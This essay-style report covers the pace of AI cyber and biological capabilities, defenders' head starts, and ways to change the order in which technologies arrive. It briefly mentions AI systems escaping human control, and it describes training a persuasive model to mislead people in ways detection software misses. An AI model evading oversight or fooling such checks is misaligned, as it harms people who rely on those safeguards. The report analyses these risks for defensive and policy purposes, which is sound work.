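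Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did better than either trend predicted. It is hard to know how much better, because they completed nearly all of the longest tasks, and only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more.

AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, though nobody was defending the network.

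AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both OpenAI models had broken in on every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

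These results show what the models can do under favourable conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that the network had no human defenders and ran software without recent patches, and that a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

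Even so, the speed of the change matters for the gap. A company that planned its defences around GPT-5.6 Sol would have found them out of date one generation of models later. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the Centre now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days.

### How long before everyone has the same tool?

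A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users and block those who misuse the model. It loses that control once it publishes the model's parameters, which makes the model *open-weight*. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and the developer cannot recall it.

How far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best models from February. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as a model from November 2025.

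Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag at the upper end of this range for a newer model, GLM-5.3. But in two outside tests described in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models at finding flaws and investigating attacks. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, so an open-weight model could catch up at that step while still lagging at the whole task.

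If the lag is four to seven months from April 2026, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would be publicly available between August and November. AISI cautions that its measurements cannot predict whether open-weight developers will repeat such a large jump. The lag could also be shorter, since a thief could copy a closed model's parameters the day its developer finishes training it.

### Giving defenders access first

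Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Its reason was that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first members. By May the project had about 50 members.

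By October Anthropic had replaced this arrangement with three levels of access, described in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The first covers defensive work such as responding to attacks. The second adds authorised attacks that test a client's security. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for the few organisations that test power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic and the US government vet each of these organisations together. The public can use weaker or more restricted models to look for flaws in their own code.

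OpenAI followed a similar plan with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with attacks, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI said it would widen that access through a programme called Daybreak.

How much each company's restraint helped defenders depended on the other's. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview and was nearly as strong in AISI's tests. If OpenAI had released it without safeguards, Anthropic's decision would have given defenders very little extra time.

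### What defenders did with the time

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Another discovery was a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. It would have let a criminal run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have since fixed it.

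Repairs have been much slower. The following counts, published by Anthropic (2026), cover its own search of free, open-source software up to 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that check | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |
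| Patch installed by most users | unknown |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The share was low partly because many reports were recent. But queues had also formed at every stage, and some maintainers had months earlier asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The security company VulnCheck is more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs in Anthropic's detailed public record, and just 15 new ones since September. Over roughly the same two months, the total on Anthropic's summary page rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Nobody outside Anthropic can fully explain the difference. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic expected people to trust figures they couldn't check.

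Many of the flaws may also be less dangerous than the first announcements suggested. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. A small number of repairs is less alarming if maintainers are sensibly leaving minor flaws until later.

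Companies can patch flaws faster when they own the code. Business customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source repairs often depend on volunteers. But even large organisations have a backlog. Partners reported about 129,000 flaws between April and July, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that just over 9,300 patches had been released by October, including those for Anthropic's own findings. One patch may repair several flaws, so the two numbers don't give an exact repair rate.

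The speed of repair now limits how much a head start helps defenders. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, its maintainers can fix ten a month, and defenders get the flaw-finding tool six months before attackers do. When attackers get the tool, the maintainers will have fixed 60 flaws, leaving 40 for attackers to find. If the maintainers could fix 20 a month, they would fix all 100 in five months. A better flaw-finding tool would make no difference, because they already have more reports than they can handle. Anthropic has accordingly said that it will shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting patches installed.

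It is harder to measure how much the time Glasswing gained reduced harm. VulnCheck linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers using only two of them. Early repair might explain this, but attackers may also have had easier targets. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were disrupted for days. To know whether staged access prevented worse attacks, researchers would need to know which tools the attackers used and what they would have done with Mythos Preview.

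In the long run, AI could make software much safer if developers use it to remove flaws before release. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, growing effort on both sides helps the defender at this later stage. Old software could remain vulnerable for years because many machines run programs that nobody maintains.

### Biological protection has to be manufactured

Protection against biological attack comes in several layers. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. Hospitals and sewage-testing laboratories can detect an outbreak early. Masks and clean indoor air slow its spread, and vaccines and drugs protect people from the disease.

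Checking DNA orders is the layer most like cyber security, because software does much of the work. In 2023 researchers led by Microsoft discovered that AI design tools had exposed a weakness in this software. They told suppliers and governments in confidence, helped to write a patch, and waited until October 2025 to publish their findings in *Science*. Wittmann and colleagues reported that the patched software caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to be harmful. Defenders had found the weakness first and repaired most of it before the public knew. But screening has largely been voluntary, and it works well only if nearly every supplier does it.

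The other layers require factories, deliveries and people to do the work. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. Britain and the United States authorised their first vaccines that December, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Better AI could have saved a few days on the design, but it would have saved much less on the trials, production and deliveries that took nearly all the time.

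A biological attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, which gives suppliers and police a chance to stop him. But an infectious agent copies itself, so the attacker would need only a small amount, while governments might need billions of doses to protect everyone. In software, by contrast, defenders can copy a finished patch for almost nothing.

Some protection can be ready before anyone knows what the threat will be. If cases of a new disease doubled every week and a vaccine took 100 days to arrive, cases would multiply about 20,000-fold before it did. If stockpiled masks and cleaner indoor air slowed the doubling to once every three weeks, cases would multiply about 27-fold. Governments could build this kind of protection years in advance, so it offers the best chance of having a defense in place before the threat appears, even if vaccines always come late.

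Publishing a flaw also has a different effect in biology. The maintainers of a program can usually repair it, so a deadline for publication puts useful pressure on them. But nobody can fix a flaw in the human body within 30 days, so publishing a dangerous design would mostly help attackers. This is why scientists who favour openness elsewhere often make an exception here.

### Can AI help an untrained attacker?

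The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to eight weeks to attempt harmless tasks that use skills from virus research. Half could use the internet and leading language models, while the rest could use only the internet.

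Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but each difference could have been due to chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

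So the trial provides good evidence that these models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It provides much less evidence about small groups of determined people, and no direct evidence about trained scientists, who need different help than beginners do. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones might give better advice, though written advice cannot fully replace hands-on practice.

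Developers' own judgements in 2026 were more cautious. OpenAI continued to treat its leading models as "High" risk in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a beginner create a known threat. It did so as a precaution and did not claim to have proved the danger. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

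These findings are consistent with the trial, because a model may save an expert months of work and still be little use to someone with no laboratory experience. If experts benefit first, the people who pose a near-term risk are few and comparatively easy to watch. Governments would then have some time to strengthen screening and build up stockpiles before models help beginners enough to create a serious danger.

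### How the fields compare

The entries below are rough judgements, and the first column summarises the evidence on fakes and persuasion.

| | False beliefs | Cyber security | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gap | about three years so far for realistic images | four to seven months before open-weight models catch up, then as long as users take to install patches | uncertain for AI-assisted threats; nearly a year from sequence to first vaccines in 2020 |
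| Can people undo the harm? | often, unless someone has acted on the belief | they can restore many systems from backups, but cannot recover secrets | they can treat the sick, but cannot reverse deaths or recall a spreading agent |
| Speed of protection | slow, because people have to trust it | hours at best, often months | months or years, except for protection already in place |
| Ceiling on harm | very high, but only through later decisions | very high for an economy; extinction only by way of another danger | a global pandemic, and possibly an existential catastrophe |

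The order in which technologies are built is easiest to influence in cyber security. A few companies control the strongest tools, and defenders with a lead of a few months can use it to fix flaws permanently. The worst outcomes are also less likely to be existential, since people can survive without most computers and rebuild them.

The worst biological disasters could do more harm than the worst computer attacks, and protection against them takes longer to arrive. By the exposure formula, even a small yearly hazard from biology could therefore matter more than frequent computer attacks. People disagree about whether any engineered disease could kill everyone or prevent civilisation from recovering, but even a lesser pandemic would be an existential risk factor.

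Weak computer security can also increase the danger in biology. Someone who stole a powerful AI model could give people planning biological attacks an ability that its developer had withheld. Good computer security at AI companies therefore protects defenders' head start in every field, which is a strong reason to improve it early.

### Does defence have to succeed everywhere?

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, consider a future in which governments regulate AI lightly and developers release very capable models openly. Some people hope that heavy investment in defensive technology would make such a world safe. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up, because some emerging technologies, including biological weapons, seem much easier to make than to defend against.

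The argument implies that defence must succeed in every field where an attack could be catastrophic. Suppose there are five such fields and defenders have a 90% chance of keeping up in each, independently of the others. The chance that they keep up in all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten fields it falls to about 35%. Attackers can also choose the weakest field, so improving defences in the others may do little more than redirect attackers to it.

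This is a serious objection to relying on defence alone, but partial success still helps. If computer attacks contribute 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk and biological attacks 0.8, preventing the computer attacks lowers the total from 1% to 0.8%. The benefit would be smaller if the same people turned to biology instead, but a pandemic wouldn't help many of the hackers who want money or secrets.

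Defenders can also combine protection with limits on access. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments watch for abilities that strongly favour attackers and prepare ways to restrict the spread of those abilities. Defence then needs to succeed only against the people who still acquire them. Fear of retaliation may deter some of these people, as some scholars think it has with nuclear weapons, but it would have little effect on an attacker who expects to remain anonymous or doesn't mind dying.

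Barnett and Scher's further reason for doubt is that AI systems might themselves escape human control, a risk that patches and vaccines cannot address. They would prefer that the world build the means to halt advanced AI development, then halt it until researchers can justify resuming. They accept that a halt would be hard to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI, and might have to last for decades. It would also be the largest deliberate change anyone has proposed to the order in which technologies are built, since it would hold back the most powerful one until the methods for controlling it were ready.

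## Which technologies come first, and whether the order can be changed

Halting advanced AI would be the bluntest way to change the order in which technologies arrive. There are milder ways, but choosing among them requires knowing roughly what order to expect if nobody intervenes.

### What people expect to come first

Kokotajlo compiled his 2020 list of developments that might come before general AI by brainstorming, asking other people and searching published lists, such as Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies and the projects of DARPA, the US military's research agency. He kept whatever seemed plausible and likely to matter for AI safety or policy. Besides persuasion tools and lie detectors, he included tools for predicting elections and wars, software that proves theorems, and ways to work out what an AI system is planning.

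The list gives no dates. Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal added a button that uses a probability for each item to generate a random future, but Kokotajlo spent only a few seconds on each of his probabilities and asked readers not to take them seriously. To get a sequence, users can enter the chance of each development in the next five years, generate a result, then revise the probabilities and repeat.

The button treats the developments as independent, which exaggerates the gaps between them. Suppose persuasion tools and lie detectors each have a 30% chance of arriving in any five-year period. If their arrivals are independent, they fall in different periods in 82% of the futures. If both depend on the same advance in language models, they will arrive in the same period much more often.

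Expert forecasts are too unstable to show which of two technologies will come first when they are only two or three years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about when machines would reach various milestones. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. A similar survey only a year earlier had put the first date at 2060 instead of 2047.

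In an earlier survey, from 2016, Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. Enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts, and the table shows four tasks whose outcomes are fairly clear.

| Task | Forecast date for an even chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | an AI beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
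| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | robots were still slower in public demonstrations in 2025 |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025, by one developer's account |

The researchers were nearly right about poker, but they wrongly expected AI to do laundry before it could write essays. They also predicted a gap of 24 years between the essay and the Putnam math competition, when the actual gap was about two years.

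Other forecasts have been wrong in a way that matters more here, by expecting an ability later and a protection sooner than they arrived. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict several AI test scores for June 2022. They expected the best model to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but it scored 50.3%. They also expected the best image classifier to be right 70.4% of the time on images altered to fool it, but it was right only 66.1% of the time. These results come from a single contest, so they are thin evidence of a general pattern.

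In his 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo guessed that AI would reach expert level in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022, so a skill closely related to persuasion arrived about three years sooner than he expected.

Forethought suggests five factors for predicting the order in which technologies arrive: what each technology requires, who is investing in it, how long adoption takes, whether one technology makes another more likely, and whether anyone is pushing for one of them. Current language models already meet most of the technical requirements for both lying machines and fact-checkers. Investment doesn't clearly favour either, because campaigns pay for persuasion and companies that sell assistants want accurate answers.

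The lying machine is easier to adopt because it doesn't need its targets' consent. Fake video also tends to come before its detector, which usually needs fakes to learn from. A deliberate effort could speed up the development and use of detectors. Without one, the abilities to deceive and to detect deception will probably appear at about the same time, and deception will come into effective use first.

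### Tasks with quick feedback

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, worries that the way developers train AI will cause its capabilities to develop in a bad order. In the Forethought interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discussed whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must lag behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science.

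He is concerned about *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A computer can test code in seconds, so a model can practise thousands of times in an afternoon. Manipulation also gives quick feedback, since a company can see at once whether a user approved of an answer or clicked a link. But nobody has a reliable way to score a philosophical argument, and a plan for managing relations between two countries may take ten years to show results.

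Dai thinks this is already happening. He finds that he can't give an AI a paper from an unfamiliar field and trust its judgement of the conclusions, and that this has barely changed while AI has improved quickly at coding and mathematics. He expects developers to extend the same training to engineering and the hard sciences, leaving philosophy, long-term strategy and even economics further behind. If he is right, people will have to decide what to do about persuasive and powerful AI before AI can give them good advice about it.

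Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) makes a similar distinction between "understanding", such as forecasting and policy analysis, and "building", such as coding and biological research. Building usually has better feedback, allows more exact mathematical models, divides more easily into separate parts, and is less political. Each difference has exceptions, but together these differences suggest that methods for speeding up one kind of work may do less for the other.

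Forecasting is a good test of the concern because it requires judgement about politics and society, and every answer can eventually be checked against what happened. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best AI model on its test, ForecastBench, had an average squared error of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. On a straight-line projection, AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

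AI has therefore made real progress on at least one task that requires understanding. Developers may also be able to get feedback on forecasts much faster. Forethought proposes that AI systems write questions about the next day's news, forecast the answers and score their forecasts. For longer forecasts, researchers could train a model only on old documents and ask it what happened next. This is hard because old web pages may have later edits that reveal the answer.

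Neither method helps much with philosophy. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* asks what makes an attempt to clarify a concept really clarifying and not just satisfying. If developers train a model on what readers find helpful, they may get one that persuades readers without being right.

Another reply to Dai is that general reasoning will improve. Language models are still poor at noticing their own mistakes, and researchers are trying several ways to teach them this skill, which would help in every subject. Dai sees some hope if current training fails outside mathematics and coding, since developers would then need a more general method, which might also work for philosophy. But neither possibility would delay persuasive AI, because developers already have all the feedback they need to train it.

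### Is the order already fixed?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that people have very little control over which technologies are developed or in what order. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone decides now. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Peter Barnett who wants the means to halt AI.) The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

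People who think the order is largely fixed mainly cite the fact that separate inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton considered such multiple discoveries the normal pattern in science. Kelly (2010) concludes that if technology does converge like this, a rerun of history should produce the same inventions in a very similar order.

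The evidence shows that an invention seldom depends on one person, but we can infer much less from it about the order of two different inventions. Nobody could have built a telephone network without electricity, so that order was fixed. But nothing about Hall's or Héroult's work required the telephone to come ten years before cheap aluminium. If neither technology depends on the other, rival inventors could have reached both in either order. The record also leaves out inventions that were possible long before anyone built them, such as Sandberg's example of semaphore systems for sending messages over long distances.

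Barnett and colleagues also point to the Aztecs, who developed irrigation, money, professional armies and cities with streets in a grid without any contact with Europe. This supports their view that societies tend to find the same solutions. But when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs did not. The Spanish were further along the same path of development, and their lead helped them destroy Aztec society.

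In their most recent example, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They present this as a sign that inventions quickly follow once they become possible, but two years is as long as many of the gaps in this debate. Their essay also accepts that people can delay or regulate a technology even if they can't prevent it, and delay is enough to change the order.

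Their economic argument is harder to answer. Countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, but they kept building nuclear weapons because nothing else was as powerful. AI that can do any job would bring such large advantages that a country without it would soon fall behind, so general AI would be very hard to hold back for long. The argument applies less to narrow tools, since no economy depends on having the best AI for lying.

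In a reply called *Technocalvinism*, Drago, the founder of another AI company, rejects total determinism and argues that people can achieve differential development. How much of it they can achieve depends on the technology.

### When one model supplies both tools

General models make the order harder to change. If a developer releases a model that can both write lies and check them, both abilities become available at once, and nobody can fund one without the other. Further training to improve the model's reasoning will probably improve both.

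The developer can still influence which ability people use. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, simply telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much better at correcting conspiracy theories than at promoting them. Forethought recommends comparing how well an AI persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything, true or false. A developer could aim to improve the first ability without improving the second.

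The developer also decides which products to build, who may use them and how prominently they appear. A company could add fact-checks to its search engine for everyone while refusing to let customers run thousands of persuasive accounts. The two abilities would still have arrived together, but fact-checking would come into effective use first.

Developers can restrict access only to models they control. In cyber security, open models catch up with the best closed ones within months, and a small open model is already highly persuasive. Restricting access may therefore delay the most advanced persuasion by some months, but it won't prevent the persuasion that small open models are already capable of. Adoption takes longer than this catching up, so there is more time to influence it. If people need three years to learn to trust a checker, shortening that by a year would do more than any plausible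 delay to the persuasive model.

### Cases where people moved a date

Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by at least a decade. He also calls them bad examples, because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget in a race with a rival. Solar power is a better example of what patient support can do. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% each time the total number sold has doubled, so ten doublings cut it by about 89%. Governments that subsidised early buyers made those doublings happen sooner. Even so, panels took decades to become competitive with fossil fuels.

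Attempts to hold technologies back have had mixed results. An international agreement banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and countries have largely kept to it. But when the US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, people copied the software across borders. A 1996 ban on federal funding for most research on human embryos slowed that work but did not stop it, because private funders and individual states paid for it.

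Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can set and enforce the rule. Training the largest AI models meets the first condition, while a lying machine that runs on a laptop meets none.

Biologists once deliberately changed the order in which technologies arrived. In 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. At Asilomar in California the following February, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under graded safety rules. Roy Curtiss then bred a strain of bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, and the American guidelines of 1976 required such weakened strains for some of the riskier experiments. A pause of less than two years was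 enough time to develop this safeguard before those experiments went ahead. But the field was small, and its members knew each other and had few commercial rivals.

Cryptographers are also trying to put a defence in place before the threat arrives. A powerful quantum computer could break most current encryption, so the US standards agency began a search for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, before anyone was known to have built such a computer. The new methods protect only the organisations that install them, and some may not do so in time. Spies can also store messages sent under the old encryption now and read them once they have a quantum computer that can break it.

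OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the closest case to the question of lies and detectors. In February 2019 the company withheld the largest version of this language model, partly because people might use it to write false news. It released the full version in November, along with a detector that recognised about 95% of the model's output. By then two graduate students had published their own copy of the model. The delay gave OpenAI time to build the detector, but hardly anybody came to rely on it, and OpenAI's later detector for stronger models worked badly.

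### Ways to speed up protection

Jonas Sandbrink, Sandberg and colleagues turned differential technological development into practical advice for governments and funders in 2022. They divide protective technologies into three kinds. *Safety technologies* change the risky technology itself, as a watermark in an image generator does. *Defensive technologies* reduce the harm without changing the technology, as a fact-checker does. *Substitutes* give people the same benefit with less risk. For example, a company that wants to sell insurance through a chatbot could use one that makes only accurate claims.

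*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024) renames the approach and says it works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change its timing relative to others. The paper suggests that both are sometimes possible. The working paper with Sandberg adds that the method can still help when a harmful technology has already spread widely, which is encouraging for defences against fake images.

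They give no general estimate of the time this could save. Sandberg's examples suggest it could save years on a neglected technology that already has a working core, and much less on one that companies are rushing to build. Foresight is the requirement less likely to be met. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft.

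Speeding up a protective technology has a great advantage over stopping a harmful one because it doesn't require everyone to agree. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of supporting a useful detector, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. The same calculation applies to ten developers who each have a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous tool. Sandberg therefore prefers to accelerate the protective technology where possible.

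Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a related programme called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to build technologies that protect without giving a central authority more power. For the spread of information, he favours systems such as Community Notes and prediction markets. This approach answers the objection that a government could turn a detector against its citizens. However, anyone can use open tools, so a forger can test fakes on an open detector and a criminal can use an open tool to find flaws.

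Buterin doesn't estimate how much time the defensive tools would save. In a 2025 follow-up, he also suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years in an emergency. That would delay both general AI and many narrow uses, including any detectors that need a lot of computing power.

The proposals most directly about social epistemology come from Forethought. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* sketches five tools:

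- notes that add context to misleading content anywhere on the internet;
- software that marks sentences which are persuasive but misleading;
- a record of how reliable each speaker has been on each subject;
- tests of whether an AI system is biased, flattering or manipulative;
- a way to trace any claim back to its source.

Forethought thinks that current language models are good enough for many useful tools like these, and that the main thing missing is serious effort to develop them. As AI takes over more research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly. The hard parts will then be paying for the computing, getting people to adopt and trust the tool, and knowing whether its answers are true.

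This forecast limits how far an early start can bring a technology forward. If a team spends two years on a fact-checker that an AI system could later build in a week, it loses most of its head start in development. Forethought therefore recommends working on problems that more computing power won't solve by itself and that companies have little reason to work on. A head start in earning trust could last longer, since people come to rely on tools they know.

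Automation could also remove an advantage that detectors have today. Forethought points out that building a good tool for tracking misinformation takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations are more likely to have. Automation would replace some of that expertise with computing power, which is available to both sides.

The tools could also do harm. Someone building a persuasive AI could train it against software that flags misleading sentences, rewarding the model for misleading people in ways the software doesn't detect. Better reasoning in subjects with little data would make AI more capable in general, which might bring general AI closer. And if a mediocre tool wins people's trust, it may recommend itself over better rivals for years. Forethought thinks this last risk doesn't justify waiting, because some tool will come first anyway. It would prefer tools that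 outsiders can inspect, built by organisations that don't profit from misleading people.

### Pacing frontier AI

In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally promised to have such evaluators. They may find reasons to slow down, but their presence alone doesn't delay anything.

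People want slower progress for different reasons. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes wanting a technology to arrive after some other development, wanting it to arrive gradually, and wanting it to arrive later. Slowing one technology changes the order only if something else continues at full speed. If every technology slowed down equally, they would arrive in the same order with longer gaps between them.

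A slowdown limited to new models would help the technologies that depend least on them. Forethought's account suggests that fact-checking tools are among these, since they mainly need further development and trust. Schools, courts and newspapers could use the extra time to learn to use the tools. But existing tools for deception would keep spreading, so the slowdown would protect people only from the stronger ones that new models would have made possible.

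How long pacing could delay advanced AI depends on who takes part. If the leading companies are six months ahead and agree to work at half speed while their rivals continue as before, the rivals catch up after a year. The most advanced AI is then six months behind where it would have been. From then on the rivals set the pace, so the delay can't be longer than the original lead unless the rivals were relying on the leaders' discoveries and slow down too. A longer delay needs an agreement that includes nearly every serious developer, which is why Amodei's third proposal matters most for the order and is also the hardest to carry out.

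Pacing could make some dangers arrive sooner. Engineers who are not training a larger model may instead use the existing one to build products, including tools for persuasion. Chips would also keep accumulating unless the agreement covered them. Kokotajlo lists this as a *hardware overhang*, in which developers can immediately run a new AI system on a vast stock of computers. Progress after the pause could then be more sudden than without a pause.

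### From a goal to a change in the gap

An example with invented numbers shows how someone might judge such a proposal. Suppose a foundation wants people in one country to have a tool for tracing claims to their sources before AI persuasion comes into effective use there. It first defines effective use as a quarter of adults regularly seeing and acting on the tool's results, and, for persuasion, as campaigns routinely influencing people through everyday conversations with AI.

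The foundation expects persuasion to reach that point in 24 months. It then estimates how long the tool would take with and without its money.

| Stage | Without the project | If the project works |
|---|---|---|
| Build the tool | 12 months | 6 months |
| Test it in public | 12 months | 12 months |
| Reach a quarter of adults | 36 months | 24 months |
| Total | 60 months | 42 months |

Without the project, persuasion comes first by 36 months. The project would save 18 months if it worked, but the foundation gives it a 40% chance, so the expected saving is about seven months. Persuaders will also learn from the published tool, which brings their date forward by perhaps two months whether or not the public adopts it. The expected gap therefore falls from 36 months to about 31.

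If AI companies also restrict access to their most persuasive models, and this delays persuasion by four months, the expected gap falls to about 27 months. Even if the project succeeds completely, the gap is still 16 months. The foundation can shorten the period without protection but can't reverse the order.

On its own, the project saves five months. If missing protection adds 1.5 percentage points to the yearly hazard, the formula for exposure during a gap implies that saving those months would raise the chance of survival by about 0.65% in relative terms. If missing protection adds only 0.025 points, the increase is about 0.01%. In the threshold model, beliefs could recover only if the gap was shorter than about three years, so the same five months might determine the society's trajectory.

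Most of the wait comes from adoption. If AI soon allows anyone to build the tool in a month, money spent on building it faster will have achieved almost nothing, but the year saved on adoption will still count. The foundation might do better to persuade a browser or search engine to show the results by default than to hire more programmers.

It could also cut the public test from twelve months to three, which would save more time than the faster building does, probably at less cost. But if people see an untested tool make a few bad mistakes, they may refuse to trust the improved version, and the 24 months allowed for adoption would then be far too short.
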